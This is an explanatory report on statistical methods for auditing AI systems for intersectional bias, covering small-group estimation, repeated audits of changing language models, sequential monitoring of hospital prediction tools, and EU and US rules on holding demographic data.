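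Below a certain size, a group can't show a statistically significant gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates that if a system rejects 90 percent of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result counts as evidence of a disadvantage. Even with equal treatment, such a system would reject all 35 about 2.5 percent of the time.

Crenshaw describes a case that failed partly because of small numbers. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions. The court wouldn't let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. The court found the difference too small to prove her case, since promoting just two Black women would have brought their numbers up to the expected level.

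Organisations often respond by leaving small groups out, as New York allows for groups below 2 percent, or by merging them, as LinkedIn does with some racial groups. Merging can hide large differences. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025) studied the physics test scores of 16,810 American college students and found differences among 19 Asian subgroups that a single "Asian" average hid. The subgroups' estimated averages differed by up to 15.8 percentage points at the start of the course, and the lowest-scoring subgroup finished at about the level where the highest-scoring one had begun.

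### Worse than either part, or worse than the sum

Crenshaw wrote that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". A statistician can test a narrow version of this claim by measuring the interaction:

interaction = Black women's rate − white women's rate − Black men's rate + white men's rate

In the table above, the interaction is 20 − 45 − 60 + 35, or −50 points. A tool could instead advance 50 percent of white men, 45 percent of white women, 42 percent of Black men and 37 percent of Black women. Black women would still do worse than any other group, but the interaction would be 37 − 45 − 42 + 50 = 0. The rate is 5 points lower for women than for men of the same race and 8 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants of the same gender, so the rate for Black women is 13 points lower than the rate for white men.

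According to *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), many audits of language models confuse these two situations. Those audits report an intersectional bias whenever a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone, which can happen when the separate effects simply add up. The paper tested 738 pairs of attributes in each of 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions. The common criterion, with the usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 when each pair was compared with the sum of its separate effects.

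The researchers then asked 13 open language models to rate the personalities of 10,000 invented Indian people, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. The stricter test found interactions in about 22 of the 738 pairs per model. The common criterion flagged 52, and only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation, although their direction depended on the prompt's wording. The models described people rather than making decisions about them, so these results don't measure harm.

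A deployer has reason for concern even if race and gender don't interact. In the additive example, the impact ratio for Black women is 37/50, or 0.74, whatever the source of the gap. The interaction matters more for finding a remedy. If the race and gender gaps add up, fixing the tool's treatment of women and of Black applicants would also fix its treatment of Black women. Otherwise, something specific to how the tool treats Black women needs attention.

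An interaction can also appear because the analyst counted records instead of people. Herlihy and colleagues examined five commercial speech-recognition systems using 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Race and gender seemed to interact when they treated every recording as independent, but once they averaged each speaker's recordings, the separate effects of race and gender explained the results well enough. One person's recordings tend to have similar error rates, so 40 recordings from one speaker are much weaker evidence than one recording each from 40 speakers.

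### Borrowing strength from other groups

If four of 20 applicants in a small group advance, the group's selection rate is 20 percent, but that number could easily be bad luck. A multilevel model combines it with what the analyst knows about everyone else:

estimate = R × the group's own rate + (1 − R) × the average rate

R = V / (V + C)

A group's true rate can be estimated as R times its measured rate plus (1 − R) times the average rate across groups. R is V / (V + C), where V is the variance of the true rates across groups and C is the variance that chance adds to this group's measured rate. Suppose the average rate is 45 percent, true rates typically differ from it by about 5 points, and a group's measured rate is 20 percent. For a group of 20, R is 0.17 and the estimate is 41 percent. For a group of 400, R is 0.80 and the estimate is 25 percent. Statisticians call this shrinkage because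 it pulls each estimate towards the average. If two groups have the same measured rate, it pulls the smaller group's estimate further.

Social epidemiologists use a version called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, describe it in roughly these steps:

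1. Choose the attributes and assign each person to one combination of them.
2. Fit a model with one overall average and a separate departure from it for each combination. This shows how much of the variation between people lies between groups.
3. Add the overall effects of sex, race, age and the other attributes. Whatever departure remains for a combination is its interaction.

The tutorial applies this to simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups. Differences between groups made up 9.4 percent of the variation between people, and the overall effects explained 91 percent of those differences. After the third step, the model shrinks each group's estimate towards the sum of the group's separate effects instead of towards one average for everyone. This usually gives a better estimate for a small group.

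The model assumes that departures from the prediction follow a bell curve centred on zero. This is reasonable if most combinations depart a little, but less so if the system treats nearly all of them as predicted and one far worse.

MAIHDA has had mixed results in tests. Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, simulated data for 192 combinations of attributes. With 2,000 or 5,000 people, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven intersectional methods, but no better than an ordinary regression that ignored interactions. With 50,000 or more, nearly every intersectional method was more accurate than that regression. On real American data, estimates from MAIHDA and the ordinary regression sometimes differed considerably. For Black men aged 60 and over living above the poverty line, the estimated rate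 of high blood pressure was 76.5 percent with the regression and 65.3 percent with MAIHDA.

Rahul and colleagues tested whether MAIHDA could identify which combinations of attributes interact. In 29 of 30 datasets where the researchers had planted no interactions, it flagged at least one. Some of those flags weren't really mistakes, because rounding answers to a questionnaire scale creates a few small interactions. But the researchers' own method flagged something in only 20 percent of similar datasets. MAIHDA therefore seems more useful for estimating how each group fares than for deciding which attributes interact. Researchers also disagree about what its results mean. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues disputed that the models reveal intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues called the concern unfounded.

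Herlihy and colleagues developed structured regression for evaluating AI systems. The analyst calculates the system's raw result for each group, such as its error rate, and then fits a regression that predicts these results from race, age, sex and relevant facts such as earlier hospital visits. The regression also has a separate term for every combination, so it can reproduce any pattern in the data. A penalty on large coefficients pushes terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the estimates equal the raw results, and with a very large one, every group gets the same estimate. The analyst chooses the penalty whose estimates best predict data held back from the fitting.

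The method assumes that groups that share an attribute tend to get similar results, or that the other facts help explain the differences. The researchers tested it by repeatedly drawing 5,000 admissions from a set of 73,988, whose true group results they knew. Its estimates were much closer to the true results than the raw figures were, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower and still contained the true results about as often as they should. Two simple shrinkage formulas from the 1950s to 1970s were almost as accurate, so a deployer doesn't necessarily need special software.

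Even the better estimates were sometimes inconclusive. The researchers detected no difference between groups in how often the system missed patients who later returned to hospital, but they concluded that the groups were too small to show whether it served them equally well.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

All these methods start from a list of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) instead proposes searching for badly treated groups. An auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If the model finds a set of people whom the system selects unusually often or rarely, the auditor can examine that set more closely. The researchers proved that finding the worst-treated group can be computationally intractable, so in practice auditors use standard machine-learning software to find a badly treated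 group, which may not be the worst.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population to keep tiny groups from dominating the search. A 40-point gap for 1 percent of the population scores 0.4, while a 1-point gap for half the population scores 0.5. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* points out that the measure therefore protects small groups least. The study also compared these scores with significance tests on data about criminal defendants and incomes, and found no single cut-off that separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

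*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. A 10-point gap with a margin of error of 7 points would count as 3, and the same gap with a margin of 12 would count as zero. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a large gap affecting a small group can still count as zero.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced a related idea, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. The developer searches for a group and a range of scores where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects those scores, and searches again. For example, if 40 percent of older Black women with a score of 30 percent turn out to be suitable, the developer raises their scores to 40 percent.

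Correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it, but the process still ends. If a group with share w of the population has scores that are off by g on average, the correction reduces the mean squared error by

w × g²

In the example, if these women are 2 percent of the population, the error falls by 0.02 × 0.10², or 0.0002. The error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If the developer ignores groups below 1 percent and differences below 5 points, the limit is 40,000. The guarantee therefore covers only groups large enough to measure, and it requires outcomes that were recorded fairly.

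### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Reports often summarise many groups with one figure, the gap between the best and worst. Chance makes this figure too large, because the group at the top has usually been lucky and the one at the bottom unlucky. If a tool gives everyone a 50 percent chance of advancing, the gap between two groups of 50 people will average about 8 percentage points. With 20 groups of 50, the largest gap will average about 26 points, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest will typically be around 0.6. Because there are more nationalities than sexes, an auditor could easily and wrongly conclude that the tool discriminates more by nationality than by sex.

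*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that comparisons of the best and worst groups suffer when data are sparse. Lum, Zhang and Bower proposed a correction in *De-biasing "Bias" Measurement* (2022). They measure the variance across groups instead of the largest gap, and subtract the part that chance would produce. If s is a group's selection rate and n its size, then

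corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average of s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

In the example with 20 groups, both terms average about 0.005, so the corrected variance is about zero, as it should be. The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of the others'. When Lum and colleagues tried the correction on a real dataset, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

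The share of variation that MAIHDA attributes to groups is less sensitive to how finely an analyst divides people. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, grouped more than 42,000 survey respondents at European research organisations by increasingly complex combinations of attributes and found no significant relationship between the number of groups and that share.

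### Which combinations matter

No formula can determine which attributes an organisation should combine. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes make 32,768 combinations, and counting them doesn't show whether disability matters more than left-handedness. Software that selects the groups can also divide people arbitrarily. *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a review of the field, warns that the groups such methods find may not reappear in other data.

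Evans and colleagues reply that the choice of which attributes to combine should come from theory and earlier research on which inequalities affect the outcome. A deployer can apply the same principle by asking how its system might fail. A face-recognition company has good reason to combine skin tone with gender, and a company that screens for unbroken work histories should combine sex with age. Discrimination law and users' complaints can suggest other combinations. An automated search can find more, as long as the deployer checks any group it finds on new data before acting on the result.

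A more troubling objection is that shrinkage can hide the people a system treats worst. In the tutorial's blood-sugar example, little variation remained between groups after the model accounted for the overall effects, so the model keeps only about 8 percent of the difference between a ten-person group's average and its predicted value. If the group's average is 10 units worse than predicted, the model's estimate is only 0.8 units worse. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that when the smallest groups all belong to one minority, the model is systematically more conservative in its estimates for that minority.

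Raw figures exaggerate how badly the worst group fares, while shrunken ones tend to understate it. In the tutorial's data, the groups' raw averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, with a standard deviation of 3.9, and the shrunken averages ranged from 34.2 to 48.1, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The model's estimate of the true standard deviation was about 3.1. An organisation should publish both sets of figures, with the number of people in each group and a confidence interval, and treat a wide interval as a reason to investigate.

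A hospital with only six Hispanic women over 80 in its sample can have a doctor read all six records instead of relying on statistics. This won't prove that the system is biased, but it may reveal a mistake that would affect similar patients.

A deployer can also invent as many test cases as it needs. Rahul and colleagues had too few personas to test most combinations of caste and class, so they wrote versions of the same persona that differed only in those two attributes. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. This approach has the same limits as a name-swap test.

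The remaining option is to wait for more data. If ten people from a group apply each month, the employer will have data on 390 of them after a little over three years, but by then it will probably be using a different system.

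## Repeating the measurement as systems and people change

An audit result can go out of date when the AI system, its users or the people it is used on change. A provider may update the model, doctors may start to ignore its alerts, and a new clinic may bring in different patients. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite a sepsis model that produced 43 percent more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic and was temporarily shut down as a result.

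Changing the cut-off score can widen the gap between groups even when the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and a hiring tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, for an impact ratio of 0.80. If the employer raises the cut-off until only 10 percent of men advance, about 6 percent of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.62.

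### One experiment run three times

An organisation that rents a language model has little control over when the model changes. To examine the consequences, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Facchini gave models from five providers a start-up pitch and asked them whether to invest and how much. As in a name-swap test, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

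The names suggested men and women of six origins, including white American, French, Han Chinese and Roma. The universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and less prestigious ones in the same countries. In each run, a model assessed 216 founder profiles 25 times each, and the whole study took 248,400 requests.

The most consistent effect was a preference for famous universities, which appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, this preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. A preference for women also appeared in all 16 runs, but it was usually smaller.

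Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Given the same prompts, it favoured famous universities by 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested (about €13,000), down from 0.47 (about €17,000). In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, but in 2026 they received no more.

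Facchini tracked nine such effects, and together they changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after allowing for the number of comparisons and the small number of names, so the evidence for an overall change is much stronger than the evidence about French names in particular.

All four providers also offered newer models by September 2026. The table shows how much more each model gave founders from famous universities on average, counting a rejection as zero.

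| Provider | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

In every pair, the nine effects as a group differed between the old and new models. For the university effect alone, only DeepSeek's change was significant after correction. DeepSeek's university gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have concluded that the university preference had weakened. The model's advantage for women also grew, from 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations.

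### Keeping track of a rented model

Facchini also read the public terms and documentation of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice before retiring a standard model, but each gave only three months for a model in the study. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated it. An annual audit, such as the one New York City requires, could easily describe a model that the employer no longer uses.

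Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed version of a model where they can, record which version answered each request, and repeat the audit when the provider announces a change. Regulators could require providers to give notice of changes and to identify the model in every response. Another proposal is to audit a whole class of models, since nearly all of them shared the preference for famous universities. This would show the direction of a bias but not its size, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 16 runs, so a deployer would still have to test its own model.

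The auditor also has to use the same test each time. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports that language models favoured ethnic-minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking claimants side by side. An organisation that switched between these formats could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in the model.

Facchini can't say why GPT-4.1 changed, partly because the 2025 responses were saved without a record of which model produced them. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day, so for the other three pairs, Facchini can't separate the effect of the new model from other changes over the year. The experiment covered one task and used only three names for each combination of gender and origin, and Facchini didn't check what people associate with those names. The preference for famous universities was large enough to be useful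 for studying change, but it isn't discrimination by a protected attribute.

Facchini repeated each 2026 model's run only once, so the study also provides little evidence of how much a model's results normally vary. GPT-4.1's results barely changed in the five weeks between the last two rounds. But over the same five weeks, the university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, even though the model's name and settings stayed the same. That change is larger than the one GPT-4.1 showed in a year.

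### When the model stays the same but the patients don't

A model can develop a gap between groups even if nobody updates it. Davis and colleagues studied about 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then applied the models to records from 2014 to 2023 and checked the results for each quarter by race and sex. Because the study used old records, the predictions couldn't affect anyone's care.

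The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell further for Black patients. All three models started out more accurate for women than for men, and these gaps widened. In the 2013 test data, the share of pneumonia cases the pneumonia model caught was about 18 points lower for women than for men, even though its accuracy was 9 points higher for women. Few women in the test data had pneumonia, so the true gap in cases caught could have been anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

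Davis and colleagues also tried updating the models whenever their predicted risks drifted too far from the overall results. They updated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. The updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women in the readmission model back to about its original size, but did not narrow the same gap in the pneumonia model. Updating made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients without closing the gap between them. It also improved that model's calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger calibration gap in later years than there would have been without updates.

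Hospitals have also checked tools already in use. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* describes CHARTwatch, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care. The tool caught a similar share of these cases across the groups studied, but gave more false alarms for the oldest patients than for younger ones.

### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

A hospital could look for new gaps every week, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for this. If a tool treats two groups alike and the hospital runs an independent test each week at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

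1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

If the hospital instead runs a test each week on all the data it has collected so far, the chance is lower because the tests overlap, but it is still nearly a third.

Dividing the 5 percent by 52 solves the problem for one year, but monitoring has no fixed end. The hospital could halve the level each time, using 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. The total would never exceed 5 percent, but the tenth test would need a p-value below 0.00005, so the hospital could miss a serious gap.

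### A test that stays valid at every look

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check after every new result. The test tracks the wealth of an imaginary sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. Her wealth tends to grow if the system is unfair and she bets well, but she can't expect to make money if it is fair.

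Suppose a hospital tool flags patients who are likely to be readmitted within 30 days, and the hospital wants to know whether it misses more Black patients than white patients. The auditor takes people who were readmitted and pairs each Black patient with a white patient. Let d be 1 if the tool missed only the Black patient, −1 if it missed only the white patient, and 0 if it missed both or neither. If b is the sceptic's bet, then

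new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × d)

She can choose any b between −1 and 1, but must do so before seeing the next pair. With a bet of 0.4, the first five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Whom the tool missed | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the Black patient | 1.4 | $1.40 |
| 2 | Neither | 1 | $1.40 |
| 3 | Only the Black patient | 1.4 | $1.96 |
| 4 | Only the white patient | 0.6 | $1.18 |
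| 5 | Only the Black patient | 1.4 | $1.65 |

To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the auditor raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a rate of 5 percent. Her wealth would pass $20 if the tool missed only the Black patient in 25 pairs and only the white patient in 10, since 1.4²⁵ × 0.6¹⁰ is about 27.

The threshold works because d averages zero when the tool is fair, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at $1. If she had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, she could stop there and average more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 percent limit therefore applies to the entire run, however often she checks.

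The size of the bet affects how quickly the test finds a real gap. If the tool misses 50 percent of Black patients and 30 percent of white patients, the best bet is 0.4, and the test raises an alarm after roughly 75 pairs. If the tool misses 40 percent of Black patients and 30 percent of white patients, the test needs about 1,300 pairs with a bet of 0.4 but only about 270 with a bet of 0.22.

The auditor doesn't know the gap beforehand, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet as results arrive. They use a method called Online Newton Step, which starts with a bet of zero and updates it after each pair:

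z = d / (1 + old b × d)

new b = old b + 2.2 × z / (1 + sum of all z² so far)

The bet must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. It rises when the tool misses only the Black patient and falls when it misses only the white patient, and these changes get smaller as evidence accumulates. Because the bet can become negative, the test can also find that the tool misses white patients more often.

In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, this test kept false alarms within the chosen limit and usually detected unfair models sooner than conventional tests with the halving correction. If one group's patients arrive more often, the auditor waits for a new patient from the other group and averages the extra results. With five groups, the auditor can run four bets at once and raise the alarm when any of them reaches $80.

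A gap that opens after years of fair results can take longer to find, because the sceptic may have lost money during those years. Adjusting the bet limits these losses but doesn't remove them. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models with methods that restart the test. But if an auditor simply starts again with $1 and the same $20 threshold, each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

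### Late outcomes and treated patients

The hospital in the example must wait 30 days to learn whether a patient was readmitted, and a tool that predicts cancer may take years to check. In the meantime, the hospital can watch for changes in each group's data and scores. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a study at seven Toronto hospitals that looked for changes in the data without waiting for outcomes. This kind of monitoring can give an early warning, but it can't show whether a tool is making more mistakes. It also wouldn't have found the fault in the algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need, because the fault was there from the start.

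Treatment causes a different problem, because a doctor who acts on a prediction may prevent the predicted outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues examine this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), using a tool that predicts readmission. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment, which may keep the patient out of hospital and make the prediction look wrong.

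Care that patients receive after a prediction can create a false gap in a tool's measured accuracy between groups. Suppose the tool correctly gives each of 100 Black patients and 100 white patients a 40 percent risk of readmission, and a follow-up appointment halves that risk. If doctors book appointments for 40 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients, 32 Black patients and 24 white patients are readmitted. The tool now seems to overestimate risk more for white patients, although it was equally accurate for both groups and the real disparity was in who got an appointment.

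One correction uses only the patients who didn't get an appointment and gives more weight to those who were likely to get one. Of the 60 Black patients without one, 24 are readmitted, and each counts as 1/0.6 patients. Of the 20 white patients without one, 8 are readmitted, and each counts as 1/0.2 patients. Both totals are 40, as predicted. In practice, doctors choose sicker patients for appointments, so the hospital has to estimate each patient's probability of getting one.

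This correction requires records of everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. It also fails if doctors book an appointment for every patient the tool flags, because there are then no flagged patients without appointments to compare them with. Assigning some appointments at random would avoid both problems, but a hospital would find that hard to justify unless appointments were scarce or their benefit was uncertain. Ignoring treatment is also risky. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that did so was the fastest to detect some faults but among the slowest to detect others.

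### How many hospitals check, and how many can

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 74 percent had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57 percent had checked all or most, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Seventy-nine percent evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. The survey didn't cover whether hospitals compared patient groups at that stage, so we don't know how common subgroup monitoring is.

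Many hospitals would struggle to do it alone. One that readmits 50 patients from a group each year would need almost eight years of data to detect a ten-point gap in missed cases. Even the national veterans' records were too sparse for some groups. They included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients from 2014 to 2023, or roughly 290 a quarter. At the overall rate, about seven of those patients would develop pneumonia each quarter. Davis and colleagues limited their racial comparisons to Black and white patients.

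Hospitals that use the same model could combine their results. According to Chang and colleagues, 80 percent of hospitals that use predictive AI get some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health records. These suppliers are well placed to compare groups across many hospitals, although combined results could hide a problem at a single hospital.

### Setting an alarm

With enough patients, the betting test will eventually detect a gap too small to matter. To ignore gaps of up to 5 percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from d:

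new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × (d − 0.05))

With a bet of 0.4, the sceptic now loses 2 percent of her wealth whenever the tool treats both patients in a pair alike. To look for gaps in either direction, the auditor runs two of these bets and raises an alarm if the wealth from either one reaches $40.

There is no standard for how large a gap between groups should trigger an alarm. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, sets a default limit of 0.05 on the difference in AUC between groups. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. *RISED* describes its defaults as starting values that users should adjust.

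A hospital can choose a better limit by considering the harm a gap would cause. If 400 patients from a group are readmitted each year, a 5-point gap in the miss rate means the tool misses 20 more of them than it would at the other group's rate. Doctors can judge whether that difference justifies an investigation. They might choose a much smaller limit for a sepsis tool, because a missed case can be fatal.

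The hospital can match its response to the strength of the evidence. If the system is fair, the sceptic has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching $10 in a single bet, and at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching $100. At $10, an analyst could check whether the hospital has changed how it records outcomes or patients' race. At $100, the hospital could suspend the tool or have doctors review its decisions until someone finds the cause. If the gap could cause serious harm, the hospital should act sooner.

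Feng and colleagues describe alerts going to a quality-assurance team, which looks for the cause and decides what to fix. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74 percent of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. Each may then wait for another to act, so one named person should receive the alerts and have the authority to suspend the tool. If only the provider can change the model, the hospital also needs to report the problem to the provider.

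The hospital should test an updated model on each group before using it, because the updates in the veterans' study sometimes left a gap in place or widened it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends reviewing alarm thresholds regularly and after major changes to a system. It also recommends recording false alarms and missed problems, which would help a hospital judge whether its threshold is too low or too high.

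## Privacy risks and the law on holding group data

A hospital that checks its model for racial gaps every quarter must either keep records of its patients' race or collect them again each time. Leaking those records or using them for another purpose can harm the patients the checks are meant to protect. Privacy law therefore limits who may hold such data. Discrimination law also discourages some organisations from collecting it, because any gap they find could later be used against them.

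### How group data can cause harm

One of the best-documented misuses of group data involved the 1940 American census, whose answers were supposed to stay confidential. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as city blocks. The counts contained no names, but they showed where people lived and helped the army force more than 110,000 people from the West Coast into camps. Congress suspended the confidentiality rule that year. In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson showed that in August 1943 the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

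Deleting names from a file doesn't make it anonymous. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff and records each person's department (one of ten), sex, racial group (one of seven), age band (one of five) and disability status. The first four items make 700 possible combinations, so many employees will be the only person with theirs. A colleague who knows those four facts about one of them can find their row and see whether they are disabled. Members of small minorities are the easiest to find. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that marginalised people can remain identifiable even in data that an organisation has "de-identified".

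Organisations also find new uses for data they already have. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, to help choose programs for prisoners. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons had to start using it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the underlying data for that purpose. Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity" for advertising, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought a housing advertisement that excluded people with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinities. The labels that allowed this exclusion could also help a company check who sees housing advertisements.

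A wrong label does little damage in an average over thousands of people, but it can do more if it stays in someone's record. If a hospital copies an ethnicity guessed from a surname into a patient's chart, another model may later use it to estimate her risk of disease, and she can't correct the label if she doesn't know about it. Andrus and Villeneuve add that people can find it hurtful when a system assigns them the wrong identity, as systems that guess gender from appearance often do to transgender people.

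People who learn of such uses may stop giving information. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after it emerged that the company had passed this data to analytics firms. When people lose trust in a monitoring program, they leave more questions blank, and those with the most reason to fear misuse are likely to skip the most. Refusing to answer doesn't fully protect them, because a company can often guess their group from the answers of people who behave similarly.

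### What stays hidden without the data

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local data often left it out. As a result, the greater vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities was largely invisible until data collection and methods of estimating race improved.

Andrus and Villeneuve describe a similar pattern with AI systems. A company releases a system, individuals report blatant discrimination, and the company hurriedly redesigns it, but less obvious problems remain. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that interviews and small studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a large demographic dataset. These methods work when people can see how a system treated them. A user notices when a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding her, but patients scored by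 the hospital algorithm couldn't have noticed that equally sick white patients had higher scores. Finding that gap required records of race and health for thousands of people.

### Why companies avoid collecting it

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related roles. Some had no access to any personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve, who draw on that study, report that legal and policy teams usually advise against collecting such data unless the law requires it. Companies worry that customers will find the questions suspicious and that explaining them will be expensive. They fear that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it will expose them to lawsuits.

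*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein and colleagues, 2019), based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, found that many teams lacked demographic data on individuals and some had only averages for a neighbourhood or school. In Britain, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on data and AI, reported in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) that many service providers struggle to get the data they need.

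These studies are better evidence of companies' reasons than of how common each reason is, because people who volunteer to discuss fairness aren't typical of their industry. It is also hard to tell a real legal obstacle from a convenient excuse. Laws differ, so the same worry can be justified in one country but not in another.

### The European Union's general ban

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing special category data unless an exception applies. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership and genetic data among the special categories. Health and sexual orientation are also included, and disability usually counts as health data. Sex and age are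 not, so a European employer can compare men and women under the GDPR's less strict ordinary rules. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The exceptions are poorly suited to monitoring. An organisation can ask for explicit consent, but regulators doubt that employees and job applicants feel free to refuse an employer. If they do feel free, some will refuse, and answers will again be missing. Other exceptions cover duties under employment law, matters of substantial public interest, and research and statistics, but each depends on an EU or national law that permits the processing. Before the AI Act, few such laws mentioned checks for algorithmic bias.

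Guessing people's ethnicity probably doesn't avoid the ban. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing special category data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a file of ethnic origins estimated from surnames would be special category data, even if many of the estimates were wrong.

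### Article 4a of the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception to the ban, letting providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, process special category data to find and correct bias. The exception didn't cover deployers, although they are often the only ones who know what happened to the people a system assessed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk. The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, reports. An organisation may use the data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

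1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
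5. The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

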